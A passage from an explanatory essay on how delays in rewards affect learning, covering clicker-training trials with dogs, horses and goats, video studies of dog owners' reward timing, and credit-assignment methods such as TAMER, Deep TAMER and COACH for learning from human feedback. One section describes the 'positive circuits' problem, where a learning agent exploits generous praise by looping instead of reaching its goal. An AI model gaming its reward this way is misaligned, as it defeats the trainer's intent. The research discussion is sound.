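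Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.054 for immediate food against late food, which is suggestive. It gives p = 0.34 for immediate food against the immediate beep with late food, and p = 0.50 for the two late-food groups against each other. The apparent benefit of the beep is three extra dogs out of 20. If the true rates were 25% and 40%, an experimenter would need about 150 dogs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

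The learning times give less support for using the beep. Dogs that got the beep at once but the food late took significantly longer to learn than dogs that got both at once (p = 0.045). They were also slightly slower on average than dogs that got both late, although Browne reports the reverse in the discussion. These averages cover only nine, four and six dogs, because they leave out dogs that never learned and a few that qualified only by responding steadily. The differences in response rate were not significant (p = 0.075), and they are partly due to the delay itself, which adds a second of waiting to every response.

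Browne then gave immediate food to the 27 dogs that had failed to learn with late food. Thirteen learned, typically within about six minutes. This suggests that the delay had hindered their learning, but no comparison group of failing dogs continued with late food, so some might have learned with more practice anyway.

The design has other weaknesses. Browne assigned dogs to groups according to how the equipment was set up at the time, not at random. Of the 111 dogs recruited, 51 dropped out, many because they were distressed or not interested in the food. Those that remained may not be typical pets. The feeder also made a noise as it released the food, and Browne suspected some dogs paid more attention to this noise than to the beep. In the third group the noise came a second late, which could have hidden some of the benefit of an immediate signal.

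A one-second delay mattered to the dogs, although rats have learned with delays of 30 seconds. The difference is partly due to practice, since those rats had 20 sessions. Browne also noticed that a second was long enough for a dog to take its head out of the box, so the late beep and food arrived when the dog was already doing something else.

The dogs that got late food and no immediate beep still heard a beep, but one second late. The comparison between 25% and 40% is therefore between a late beep and an immediate one, and it can't show how either would compare with no beep at all.

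### Trials in which the click did not help

Trials with pets and farm animals have mostly compared a click followed by food with food alone. Feng and colleagues found five such trials, two with horses, two with dogs and one with dwarf goats. Only the goats learned faster with the signal. *Function matters* points out that the goats also heard a tone after wrong responses, which may explain why they learned faster.

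In *Clicker increases resistance to extinction but does not decrease training time*, Smith and Davis (2008) trained 35 basenjis at the dogs' homes to touch a traffic cone with their noses. Eighteen dogs heard a click about a second before each piece of food, and 17 received only food. The clicker group needed about 52 trials and the other group about 62, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). A study this small could have missed a modest benefit.

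Smith and Davis then stopped giving food. The dogs in the clicker group, which still heard a click for each touch, kept going for about 41 trials, compared with 26 for the others. The click may itself have been rewarding. It may also have made it harder for the dogs to notice that the food had stopped, since part of the usual sequence was still there.

Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, tested shelter puppies that showed no sign of earlier training. They compared food alone, food after a click, and food after the made-up word "chee", with 25 to 30 puppies in each group. In the first experiment, the puppies had to sit for longer and longer. Those trained with food alone got significantly further than those that heard the word. The clicker group fell in between and did not differ clearly from either. In the other two experiments, the puppies learned to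 touch a cone from increasing distances or to touch particular wooden blocks, and the three methods worked about equally well.

Dorey, Blandina and Udell (2020), in *Clicker training does not enhance learning in mixed-breed shelter puppies*, made a similar comparison with 30 puppies learning to stay over 50 trials each. Gilchrist and colleagues report that puppies trained with food alone got significantly further than those trained with the clicker, while puppies that heard praise before the food fell between the two groups. When Dorey and colleagues taught other puppies to wave a paw, they found no difference.

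*What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020) pooled six studies of 23 dogs, horses and goats and found that clicker training had a medium effect compared with a period without training. The pooled Tau-U, which measures how consistently an animal's scores during training exceed its scores beforehand, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 means no overlap. This result does not contradict these trials, because it shows only that animals learn when people give them clicks and food, and they might have learned just as much from the food alone.

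The wider review of 34 studies can't show whether clicks are more useful when food is late, because most did not report the timing. Twenty-three did not clearly state how soon the signal followed the behaviour, and 20 did not state how soon the food followed the signal.

### When there is a gap to fill

Grice's rats benefited greatly from a signal, but most of the pets did not. The most likely reason is that a signal can make up for a delay only if the delay does harm. *Function matters* observes that the clicker trials used simple behaviours and delivered food nearby and soon after the behaviour. Even without a click, the animals were getting nearly immediate rewards.

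Late food may do little harm in some of these tasks. A puppy learning to sit for longer is probably still sitting when the food arrives, whereas Browne's dogs had already taken their heads out of the box.

An animal that hears no click may still have another signal that food is coming. Smith and Davis noticed that some dogs in both groups watched the trainer's hand as it moved towards the food bowl. For these dogs, the trial may have compared a click and a hand movement with a hand movement alone. The trainer could not easily have hidden this signal, whereas Browne used a screen that hid it.

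A trial with a longer delay and a more exacting task did find a benefit. Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025, *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*) taught 28 young Labradors to find the one box in a row that held a target smell, then sit close to it and face it. The trainer rewarded the dogs by throwing a ball. Half of them also heard a click about a second after a correct response. In the sessions the researchers timed, the ball took more than three seconds to arrive in both groups.

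In the last stage of training, when the trainer had to stay about 2.5 metres away, the clicker group needed an average of 36 trials and the other group 68. Every dog in the clicker group met the standard for this stage, but five of the 14 dogs trained without a click never did. In a later test, both groups found the smell about equally often, but the clicker group faced the right box in 92% of trials, compared with 69% for the other group. The clicker group also sat about 9 centimetres closer to the box.

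The dogs without a click made the mistakes one would expect from a late reward. Many looked up for the ball or back at the trainer, and some backed away from the box to catch it. One started lifting a paw. Lazarowski and colleagues think the late ball rewarded these movements by accident, though looking for it could also be simple anticipation, like pigeons pecking when food is due.

A long delay alone apparently did not make the click useful. In the second-to-last stage, the ball already came about three seconds late, yet the two groups learned equally fast in that stage and the earlier ones. Lazarowski and colleagues think the looser standards in those stages hid the effect. If a trainer accepts any reasonable sit near the box, a dog that has begun to look away still passes. One experienced trainer worked with every dog and knew which ones were in the clicker group, so the trainer's expectations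 could also have influenced the results.

A 2004 horse trial by J. L. Williams and colleagues fits this explanation less well. According to Smith and Davis, the click came 5 seconds before the food but did not help. The horses may have had other signs that food was coming, and Williams and colleagues said such signs were difficult to remove from ordinary training.

### Late clicks

A click helps with timing only if it is on time, and all three explanations predict trouble if it is late. A late click that acts as a reward strengthens whatever the animal is doing when it hears it. One that acts as a marker draws attention to the wrong moment, and one that acts as a bridge connects the food to behaviour that came after the one being trained. If a trainer had clicked by hand for Browne's dogs and reacted a second late, the click would have come as the dog was leaving the box.

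Lazarowski and colleagues describe poor timing as a common error in clicker training and warn that it can quickly teach unwanted behaviour. They say nobody knows whether a late click does more or less harm than late food. A late click could do more, because it marks one moment so clearly. Even a skilled trainer needs time to react, and the dog owners Browne filmed took an average of 0.62 seconds to praise their dogs. A clicker can reduce a delay of several seconds to roughly the trainer's reaction time, but no further.

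### Marking first and judging later

A clicker lets a trainer mark the moment of a behaviour and deliver the food reward afterwards. A person training a program could separate the two steps further. In the corridor, the trainer could tap a key when the robot turns left, then take a few seconds to decide whether the turn was good. The program would record the time of the tap and apply the later rating to that moment.

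Suppose the tap comes 0.4 seconds after the turn and the rating 3 seconds after the tap. With the tap, the program has to correct only for the 0.4 seconds. Without it, the program would have to correct for the full 3.4 seconds, and this delay would probably vary more because some judgements are harder than others.

The program can store the exact time of the tap, so the tap doesn't have to be rewarding, memorable or long. It should carry no value. If the program counted each tap as a reward, a late tap would strengthen reversing before the trainer had given any rating. The trainer should tap for bad turns as well as good ones, so that a tap doesn't mean "good". Lieberman and colleagues likewise gave their signal after both right and wrong choices.

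A single tap still doesn't indicate how much of the surrounding behaviour the trainer is judging. A second tap could mark where the behaviour began, but the trainer would have to recognise the beginning before knowing how the behaviour would turn out.

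## Observations of when and why people give rewards

Outside the laboratory, trainers decide when to give a reward and what it is supposed to mean, so researchers have to watch them to find out how early or late they give rewards and how consistent they are.

### Dog owners at training clubs

Browne filmed 15 owners with their dogs, mostly puppies, in beginners' classes at three clubs in New Zealand. The owners wore microphones and followed the class as usual, and Browne gave them no instructions about rewards. Browne then used the video, at 25 frames a second, to time what the owners did after each correct "sit" or "down". For a sit, timing started when the dog's rump touched the ground.

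Most owners praised the dog first and then gave it food. Praise came an average of 0.62 seconds after the sit, with averages for individual owners ranging from 0.28 to 1.67 seconds. The average delay for food was 0.98 seconds, with individual averages from 0.12 to 2.34. However, Browne timed a second reward from the first one, so food that followed praise came roughly 1.6 seconds after the sit, based on adding the two overall averages.

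The same owner could also be quick one moment and slow the next. *Timing of reinforcement during dog training* (Browne, Starkey and colleagues, 2011), an early report on seven of the owners, found that the first reward came 0 to more than 5 seconds after the response. In seven trials of the full study, the reward arrived at the same moment as the response. Nobody can react that fast, so these owners presumably saw the dog start to sit and acted before it finished.

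The owners often gave no reward for a correct response. The dogs obeyed 958 of the 1,810 commands that Browne could analyse, and the owners rewarded 405 of these responses, or 42%, with praise or food.

Browne noticed one owner repeatedly rewarding the wrong behaviour. The dog moved from sitting to lying down before the reward arrived, so its position no longer matched the command. Delay makes this kind of mistake possible, but Browne did not count how often it happened or report whether the dog began to lie down more.

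Owners who took longer to praise tended to have more obedient dogs (r = 0.61, p = 0.015), the opposite of what Browne expected. Browne suggests that people may expect an experienced dog to hold its position for longer before they reward it, in which case obedience would cause the delay. The study tested several other correlations, so this one could be a coincidence. The films show how late the rewards were, but because nobody assigned the owners their delays, we can't tell from them how the lateness affected learning.

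### Signals the owners did not intend

Browne's experiment suggested that a delay of even one second could hinder a dog's learning, yet dogs in ordinary classes do learn. Browne suspected that owners were unknowingly giving their dogs an earlier signal. In a second study, 21 owners spent up to ten minutes teaching their dogs something new, usually at home. The tasks included touching a ball on a pole and putting two feet on a mat. Browne could time 287 of the 758 rewarded responses.

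In 216 of the 287 cases (75%), the owner moved first, usually by extending a hand with food towards the dog or reaching for food in a pocket. These movements began 0.31 seconds after the response on average. In the most common sequence, the owner moved after 0.32 seconds, spoke or clicked 0.24 seconds later, and delivered the food after another 0.83 seconds. The food therefore arrived about 1.4 seconds after the response, but the dog could see it coming more than a second earlier.

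Owners also differed in whether they moved or gave deliberate feedback first. Seven moved first in every trial, although one of these owners had only one trial. The owner who had brought a clicker gave deliberate feedback first in 10 of 12 trials.

A dog may learn to treat an owner's unintended movements like a click, as a signal that a treat is coming. Even well-timed praise may come after the owner's hand has already moved. An owner who promptly praises a dog for sitting but reaches for the treats as it gets up again could reward getting up.

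Browne found that food followed in 94% of the trials in which a movement came first, compared with 69% of those in which the owner's voice or a click came first. Browne argues from this that the dogs may have linked food more strongly with movements than with praise. But the comparison favours movement, because Browne counted a hand movement only if it ended with food in front of the dog's mouth, which excluded cases where an owner fumbled with the treats and then gave none. The study also did not measure learning or include feedback that came before the response. The movements could plausibly have rewarded the dogs or marked the right moment for them, but the study did not test this.

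A program that learns from key presses can't see the trainer's finger moving towards the key, so it gets no signal until the trainer has finished judging and pressed it. A dog may get a signal in about half the time its owner takes to speak. Dogs' ability to cope with slow owners is therefore weak evidence that a program would cope with the same delay.

### Where the usual estimate comes from

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* took its estimate of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds from earlier work on TAMER, whose designers relied partly on laboratory reaction times. In 2009, Knox and Stone reproduced a graph from a 1984 study by psychologist William Hockley to support their assumption that no trainer can respond in less than 0.2 seconds.

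The evidence for the upper limit is weaker. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. To explain their method, they used a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.56 seconds, which puts more than a fifth of delays beyond 0.8 seconds. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they used a range of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds for a later task. These ranges are settings for an algorithm, and they differ in both the shortest and the longest delay.

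Hockley's participants decided whether an item belonged to a small set, which they either could see or held in memory. The graph shows how long one participant took to answer "no" correctly for sets of three, four and five items. When the items were on display, a larger set slowed even the quickest answers, so the whole distribution shifted towards longer times. When the items were in memory, a larger set hardly changed the quickest answers but made the slow ones slower.

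A program can correct for the delay a harder judgement adds by subtracting more time, provided that every press slows by the same amount. But if the harder judgement mostly lengthens the slow presses, the delays also become more irregular, and subtracting a larger constant would move the quick presses too far back.

### Judging something that moves

In a reaction-time experiment, each trial starts at a definite moment and requires one answer. A trainer watching a robot must first notice that something worth judging has happened, then decide whether it was good and whether to press at all. It may also be unclear when the behaviour occurred. If a left turn takes a second, one trainer may respond to its start and another to its end, so they would press a second apart even if they reacted equally fast.

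Browne's owners had an easier job in this respect because they had asked for a familiar behaviour, and a sit has a clear end. Even so, the slowest owner took 1.67 seconds on average to praise, more than twice the top of the usual range. People alone at a screen might be quicker and more consistent, though, since classes are distracting and speaking differs from pressing a key.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe TAMER as assuming that feedback is delayed only by the time needed to make a judgement and communicate it. Both times depend on the task. Handing over food takes longer than speaking, and a detailed score probably takes longer to choose than a simple verdict. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) uses only "good" and "bad", partly because people find it difficult to give fine-grained scores.

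Some judgements take far longer than a second. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), people judging responses from programs that simulate users took an average of 73 seconds for material from Reddit and 51 seconds for chats, including the time to read the text and complete a comprehension check. The Reddit judgements also took longer per word (0.185 seconds against 0.125), so the amount of text does not fully explain the difference. Both averages were well above the medians because some judgements were especially slow.

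Despite this delay, it was clear what people were judging, because the text did not change while they read it. A half-second delay can cause more confusion than a one-minute delay if the learner keeps acting in the meantime.

### Rewards for what should happen next

TAMER also assumes that people give feedback on something the learner has already done. But in Thomaz and Breazeal's study, people teaching a program in a virtual kitchen sometimes meant their feedback for its next action.

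Suppose the program has just put down a spoon and is standing next to a bowl. The trainer presses "good" to encourage it to pick up the bowl. The program treats the press as a reward for putting down the spoon. If it then fails to pick up the bowl, the trainer may press again, which strengthens the wrong action further.

One solution is to give the trainer another way to guide the program. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe versions of this, including one in the virtual kitchen where the user points out an object on the screen and the program takes actions that lead to it. They cite evidence that guiding a program's exploration is the most natural and efficient way to use human feedback. A separate signal for guidance should make early rewards rarer, if trainers remember to use it.

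### Praise as a comment

Trainers also tend to give more praise than criticism, even to learners that are doing badly. Knox and Stone report that 16 of Thomaz and Breazeal's 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when the program generally performed worst. Over all of training, 69.8% of rewards were positive. In two of Knox and Stone's own experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. These trainers included eight whose Tetris programs could not clear even ten lines a game.

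This generosity causes trouble if the program tries to collect as much reward as possible. Imagine a trainer who gives a robot +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step away from it. The session ends when the robot reaches the goal, which is five steps away. Walking straight there earns 5, while stepping forward and back earns 0.5 every two steps, indefinitely. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, stepping back and forth is worth about 25 and walking to the goal is worth 4.9. With γ at 0.5, the values are 1.0 and 1.9, so the program chooses the goal.

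Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. The trainer in the example judged every step correctly and could have given every reward on time, but the program still learned a spurious behaviour. In principle, a trainer could prevent it by making sure no loop earned a net reward, but Knox and Stone think this would feel very unnatural.

To study the problem, Knox and Stone used recorded feedback from 19 Mountain Car trainers to build a fixed model of each trainer's rewards. They then let programs learn from these models with different values of γ. This experiment and a live one, in which people trained a robot in a simulated maze, supported their recommendation to use a low γ for tasks that end at a goal. The live experiment was an important check because a person might change their feedback when a program began going in circles, which the fixed models could not do. Knox and Stone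 also reduced the problem by sending the robot back to the start when it reached the goal, so that reaching the goal no longer ended its chance to earn rewards.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* cites earlier research in which programs that treated feedback as a reward to maximise fell into similar loops. It concludes that praise is better understood as a comment on what the learner did. A trainer who says "good" when a robot turns back towards the goal probably means that turning back was the right response to a mistake, and does not want the robot to make the mistake again.

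### The same step, praised or punished

What counts as good may also depend on how the learner usually behaves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which online recruits trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

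Each person trained the dog for three rounds. After every step, they moved a slider between −50, for severe punishment, and 50, for generous reward, with 0 meaning "do nothing". The researchers had programmed all the dog's movements in advance. It behaved as described in the first two rounds, but in the third, every dog took the "alright" route. They compared the feedback on the first step of that round:

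| How the dog had behaved before | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Timing can't explain the difference, because everyone gave feedback after each step. The researchers had told people how skilled the dog was, so the feedback may partly reflect that description. People in the same group often disagreed, as the large standard deviations show.

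People seem to have compared the step with the ideal route as well as with the dog's earlier behaviour. If feedback depended only on improvement, a dog that had been alright and was still alright should have received about 0, and one that had been good should have received the harshest punishment. Instead, the dog that had been alright got the lowest average, although the difference between these two groups was not significant.

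If a learner improves during training, people may punish an action they praised earlier. A program that averages all the feedback on that action will get a misleading value, even if it assigns every signal to the right moment. The change could also look like a timing error in the program's log.

### Feedback that fades

Trainers usually give less feedback as training goes on. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared four groups of trainers, some competing and some required to use facial expressions as well as key presses. In all four groups, feedback became more frequent early in training and then dropped sharply. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. They said they did not think they could train the program to play any better.

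Trainers may also expect more for the same reward as the learner improves. Knox and Stone suspect this, and cite as partial evidence a study of Cobot, a program that learned from the feedback of many users in an online text-based community. If praise declines for this reason, the decline still carries information about the learner's progress. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* points out that trainers could also praise less because they are tired, in which case the decline would reveal nothing about the learner.

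*Learning Something from Nothing* raises the question of whether a program that receives zero when the trainer is silent should keep its current behaviour, because zero is better than −1, or try something else in the hope of +1. Misinterpreting silence could lead a robot back to a spurious behaviour. Suppose a trainer praises the first 50 left turns and then says nothing about the next 50, because the robot has clearly learned to turn. If the program counts each silence as a reward of 0, the average reward for turning left falls from 1 to 0.5. If a spurious behaviour had an average of 0.6 when the robot last tried it, the robot may now go back to that behaviour.

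TAMER learns only when the trainer gives feedback. Knox and Stone designed it this way because a silent trainer may be distracted, or may be satisfied with the result and have finished training. Browne's films suggest that ignoring silence is sensible even early in training, since the owners gave no reward for 58% of correct responses.

How much feedback people give also depends on what the program shows them. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues studied how an agent could encourage people to give more and better feedback. According to Knox and Stone, displaying the agent's confidence or its past performance changed both the number of rewards people gave and how well the agent learned. When a trainer gives no feedback, the screen design may therefore be part of the reason.

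Facial expressions might supply feedback after people tire of pressing keys. In the facial-feedback study, trainers who had to use both expressions and keys pressed the keys about as often as those who used only keys. But trainers' expressions may change before they press a key, just as the dog owners usually moved their hands before they spoke. If a program assumed the same delay for a smile and a key press, it could credit a trainer's approval of a single turn to two different moments. It would also have to distinguish a smile at the turn from a smile at something else in the room.

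### Fitting a correction to the trainer

The delays Browne measured vary so much between owners that a single correction could fit some of them badly. Suppose a program shifts every signal back by 0.62 seconds, the owners' average delay for praise. That is 0.34 seconds too far for the owner who averaged 0.28 seconds and 1.05 seconds too little for the owner who averaged 1.67. If the program acted every 150 milliseconds, as in Mountain Car, it would credit an action about two steps too early for the first owner and about seven steps too late for the second.

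Before training starts, a program could measure each trainer's usual delay, for example by asking the trainer to press a key whenever the robot turns. This would account for differences in average delay between trainers, but it would be less useful for a trainer who responds instantly to one action and takes several seconds over another. A simple test would also probably underestimate how long real judgements take.

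Early feedback would be a problem even if the trainer always reacted after the same delay, because the time of the press can't show whether the trainer was reacting to one action or asking for the next.

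## Delay-correcting algorithms and their tests with simulated trainers

A program that learns from key presses can't observe which moment the trainer was judging, so its designer must build in a guess about the delay. Researchers developed the best-known guesses between 2009 and 2019. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses methods from that period, including TAMER, Deep TAMER and COACH, to illustrate learning from a human observer. It discusses what the feedback in these methods means rather than when it arrives.

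### How TAMER divides a press

TAMER starts from an assumed density f, a curve that shows how likely each possible delay is. If an action began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it, Knox and Stone define its credit as the area under the curve between those times:

credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

If the curve is right and the trainer meant only one action, each action's credit is the probability that the trainer meant that action. The credits of all recent actions add up to 1.

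Suppose every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely, and the agent starts a new action every 0.2 seconds. If the trainer presses the button just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because the shortest possible delay is 0.2 seconds. The three actions before it get a third each. If the trainer meant only one of those three, two thirds of the credit goes to the wrong actions. If the trainer presses the button halfway through an action, the four actions before it get 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 of the credit.

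In Mountain Car, with assumed delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds and actions lasting about 0.15 seconds, a press at the end of an action splits the credit among the three actions before that one. Starting with the most recent, they get 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. Even if the assumed distribution of delays is right, most of the credit goes to the wrong actions.

Longer actions, like those of the robot Nexi, reduce the problem because a credit window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds usually falls within a single action. But credit for a press half a second after a change of action would still be split evenly between the old and new actions. To make changes less frequent, Knox and colleagues had the robot repeat its last action whenever several actions had the same predicted reward.

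### When repetition helps

The misplaced credit need not fall on the same actions every time. Suppose the trainer wants to reward a left turn, and the trainer's delays really do vary evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. The turn is then equally likely to be the first, second or third of the three credited actions. Over many presses, the average credit is:

| Action | Average credit per press |
|---|---|
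| Two steps before the turn | 1/9 |
| One step before | 2/9 |
| The turn | 3/9 |
| One step after | 2/9 |
| Two steps after | 1/9 |

The turn receives clearly more credit than the actions around it if those actions vary. But a reverse that always follows the turn receives two thirds as much credit as the turn, no matter how often the trainer presses.

A more consistent trainer can get worse results. If the press always comes 0.6 seconds after the turn begins, the turn is always the middle of the three credited actions, so the actions just before and after it get as much credit as the turn every time. A narrower window in the right place would have credited only the turn.

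### Weighting the prediction or the reward

The effect of shared credit also depends on how the program uses it. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, distinguish two versions of TAMER. The original version multiplies its predicted feedback for each recent action by that action's credit, adds up the results and compares the total with the press. The later version, which Nexi used, applies the credit to the reward instead. Each action gets its share of the press and of any other presses nearby, and the program learns to predict the sum of those shares.

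Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, used a different rule when they adapted TAMER to a neural network that learns from screen images. Their program pulls its prediction for every credited action towards the full value of the press, and the credit determines only how hard it pulls. If h is the press, c an action's credit and Ĥ its predicted feedback, the three rules try to reduce these errors:

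- Weighting the prediction: h − Σ c·Ĥ, summed over recent actions
- Weighting the reward: Σ c·h − Ĥ, summed over the presses that follow one action
- Deep TAMER: Σ c·(Ĥ − h)², summed over recent actions

Imagine a program that has almost learned the turn. It predicts 0.9 for turning and 0 for the actions just before and after. A "good", worth 1, now arrives, and each of the three actions has a credit of one third. If the program keeps a separate prediction for each action, they change as follows:

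| Rule | Turn, now at 0.9 | Each neighbour, now at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting the prediction | Rises | Rises by the same amount |
| Weighting the reward | Falls towards 0.33 | Rises towards 0.33 |
| Deep TAMER | Rises towards 1 | Rises towards 1, at first ten times as fast |

Under Deep TAMER's rule, the neighbours gain more than the turn because their predictions are further from 1.

The difference persists over many presses. Suppose the trainer presses once to praise each of ten turns and at no other time, and the two neighbouring actions are new each time. Each program starts with predictions of 0 and trains on these ten presses until its predictions stop changing. Weighting the prediction gives the turn a value of 2.5 and each neighbour 0.25. Because the turn is there every time, its prediction comes to account for most of each press, leaving little for the neighbours. Weighting the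 reward gives all of them 0.33, and Deep TAMER's rule gives all of them 1.

Early in training, the turn would still be ahead under all three rules, because it gets ten times as many updates as any neighbour. More training on the same presses removes that lead under the last two rules. Deep TAMER reuses presses a lot, since it stores every one and trains again on a sample of them every ten steps.

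Repetition therefore helps Deep TAMER only if the trainer also sometimes criticises the neighbouring actions. Suppose an agent does X half the time, at random, and the trainer says "good" to X and "bad" to everything else. Deep TAMER's predictions then settle at 1/3 for X and −1/3 for the other actions. X correctly ranks higher, but the difference is only a third of what it should be. Weighting the prediction recovers the true values of 1 and −1 if the assumed delays are right. Real trainers tend to praise more than they criticise, so a spurious behaviour next to one the trainer likes may go uncorrected for a long time.

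Another drawback of weighting the reward is that it adds presses together. Five quick presses of "good" teach the program to predict a reward of 5, so a single "good" later on is lower than predicted. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes a robot that had learned to stay still but moved off after a single reward for staying, because the small reward had lowered its prediction.

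### A wide window

Deep TAMER assumes that feedback comes 0.2 to 4 seconds after the behaviour it judges. Warnell and colleagues tested it on a bowling video game that ran at about 20 steps a second, so each press of a feedback button applied equally to about 76 steps. Trainers pressed about once every 25 steps, so a typical step received feedback from three presses. The window allows for slow trainers, but a stray movement within it receives the same feedback as the movement the trainer noticed.

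Poole and Lee report that a window of about this width worked well in the game, and that the gamma density Knox and Stone had used to explain their method did far worse. The gamma density puts about 87% of the credit on the last second before the press, and the wide window only about 21%. The trainers may have been judging several seconds of play at a time, or the wide window may have helped simply by giving the network more examples to learn from with each press. Either way, a density chosen from reaction times alone would have worked poorly in this game.

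Wide windows can cause trouble when an agent can choose between opposite actions. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran Deep TAMER in the video game Minecraft with a window from 0.2 to 2 seconds. The agent sometimes got stuck turning left and right in a loop. They attribute this to overlap between the windows of successive presses, which gave the two turns conflicting feedback.

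### A fixed shift

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In COACH, a "good" directly raises the probability of recent actions and a "bad" lowers it, without the algorithm predicting feedback. To correct for delay, COACH moves each piece of feedback back by a fixed number of steps, then uses an eligibility trace to spread the credit further into the past.

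The developers tested COACH on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They moved each press back by six steps, or 0.198 seconds, which is at the bottom of the range of human delays they cite. The trace has to account for any longer delay. For ordinary presses, its decay factor λ was 0.95 per step, which halves the credit about every 0.45 seconds. If a trainer took 0.6 seconds to respond, the action the trainer was judging would be 12 steps earlier than the shift assumed. It would get 54% as much credit as the action at the assumed moment, and less than any of the actions in between.

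The trainer also had a button worth +4, for rewarding a long sequence of actions. Its trace had a λ of 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still got about 70% of full credit. Because each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, a single accidental press would have strengthened nearly everything the robot had done.

Arumugam and colleagues adapted COACH to neural networks. Their version, Deep COACH, moves each press back by one step, which they describe as just over a second. But according to a footnote, the agent takes four actions a second, which would make a step only a quarter of a second. The discrepancy matters because Deep COACH's trace fades quickly, with a λ of 0.35, so the action at the assumed moment gets about 65% of all the credit. If a step lasts a quarter of a second and the trainer takes a full second to respond, the action the trainer was judging came three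 steps before the assumed moment and gets only 4% as much credit.

Deep COACH also applies each press to at most the last ten steps, and only to those since the previous press. Praise therefore can't reward behaviour that the trainer has already judged. But if a trainer presses "good" again a few steps later to emphasise the same action, the second press rewards only what the agent did after the first.

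Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that a window may contain behaviour the trainer did not mean to judge, so they added a term that keeps the probabilities of the different actions fairly even. A few misleading presses are then less likely to commit the agent to one action, and the trainer can change its behaviour with a few more presses.

### When the guess is wrong

Overestimating the trainer's delay can do more harm than underestimating it. COACH gives no credit to actions more recent than its shift, so if the shift is longer than the trainer's real delay, the target action gets no credit from the press. If the shift is too short, the trace still gives the target some credit. TAMER's credit window has a limit at both ends. If the window covers actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the press, a trainer who takes a full second to respond rewards only actions that came after the target.

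None of these methods can handle a press that comes before the action it is meant for. Warnell and colleagues explicitly set the weight to zero in that case, and the other methods also apply a press only to earlier actions. A wider window doesn't help, because it only extends further back.

### DQN-TAMER's simulated trainers

To find out how much harm a delay does, researchers can replace the trainer with a program whose delays they control. *DQN-TAMER* did this with two small video games. In the first, an agent had to find its way through a maze on an 8 × 8 grid, starting five squares from the goal. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for every step. The simulated trainer labelled a step "good" if it brought the agent closer to the goal, counting squares across and down, and "bad" otherwise. In the second game, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid had to pick up a passenger and drive to a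 destination, and the trainer judged its steps the same way.

When the feedback was late, it arrived after 0, 1 or 2 steps with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The learners that allowed for delay did not know these figures, and treated the three delays as equally likely. The experiment compared four learners:

| Learner | What it learns from | How it treats delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (DQN) | The game's rewards | Gets no feedback |
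| DQN with reward shaping | The game's rewards with the feedback added | Ignores it |
| Deep TAMER | Feedback only | Spreads credit over recent steps |
| DQN-TAMER | Both, with a separate prediction for each | Spreads credit over recent steps |

DQN-TAMER chooses the action with the highest sum of the two predictions. It gradually reduces the weight of the predicted feedback, so the trainer guides its early exploration and the game's own rewards eventually determine its choices.

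The results are averages over 30 runs, excluding the most extreme ones. In the maze, the learner that received prompt feedback as well as the game's rewards did better than the plain DQN, but when the feedback was late, the two performed about equally well. DQN-TAMER performed best when feedback was late and infrequent. All the learners did worse when feedback was rarer, particularly Deep TAMER, which learned only from feedback. Deep TAMER also stopped improving when the trainer left after 30 rounds, whereas DQN-TAMER continued to improve in both games.

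Elsewhere, the paper makes the stronger claim that feedback can have "totally 'negative' effects" on a learner that ignores the delay. The reported results don't support this, because a learner that does as well with late feedback as with none has lost the benefit of the feedback but hasn't been harmed by it.

Harm is possible in principle, though, and the simulated delays show how. Suppose the agent is moving back and forth between two squares, one step towards the goal and one step away, and the trainer judges every step. Feedback that arrives one step late always lands on the opposite move, and this happens 60% of the time. The average verdict on each move then depends on how the learner assigns credit:

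| How the learner assigns credit | Step towards the goal | Step away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the delay | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Treats delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps as equally likely | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| Uses the true probabilities | +0.04 | −0.04 |

An agent that ignored the delay would learn to move away from the goal. Assuming equal probabilities would reduce the error by two thirds, but the agent would still favour moving away. It would favour moving towards the goal only if it used the true probabilities, and then only by a small margin.

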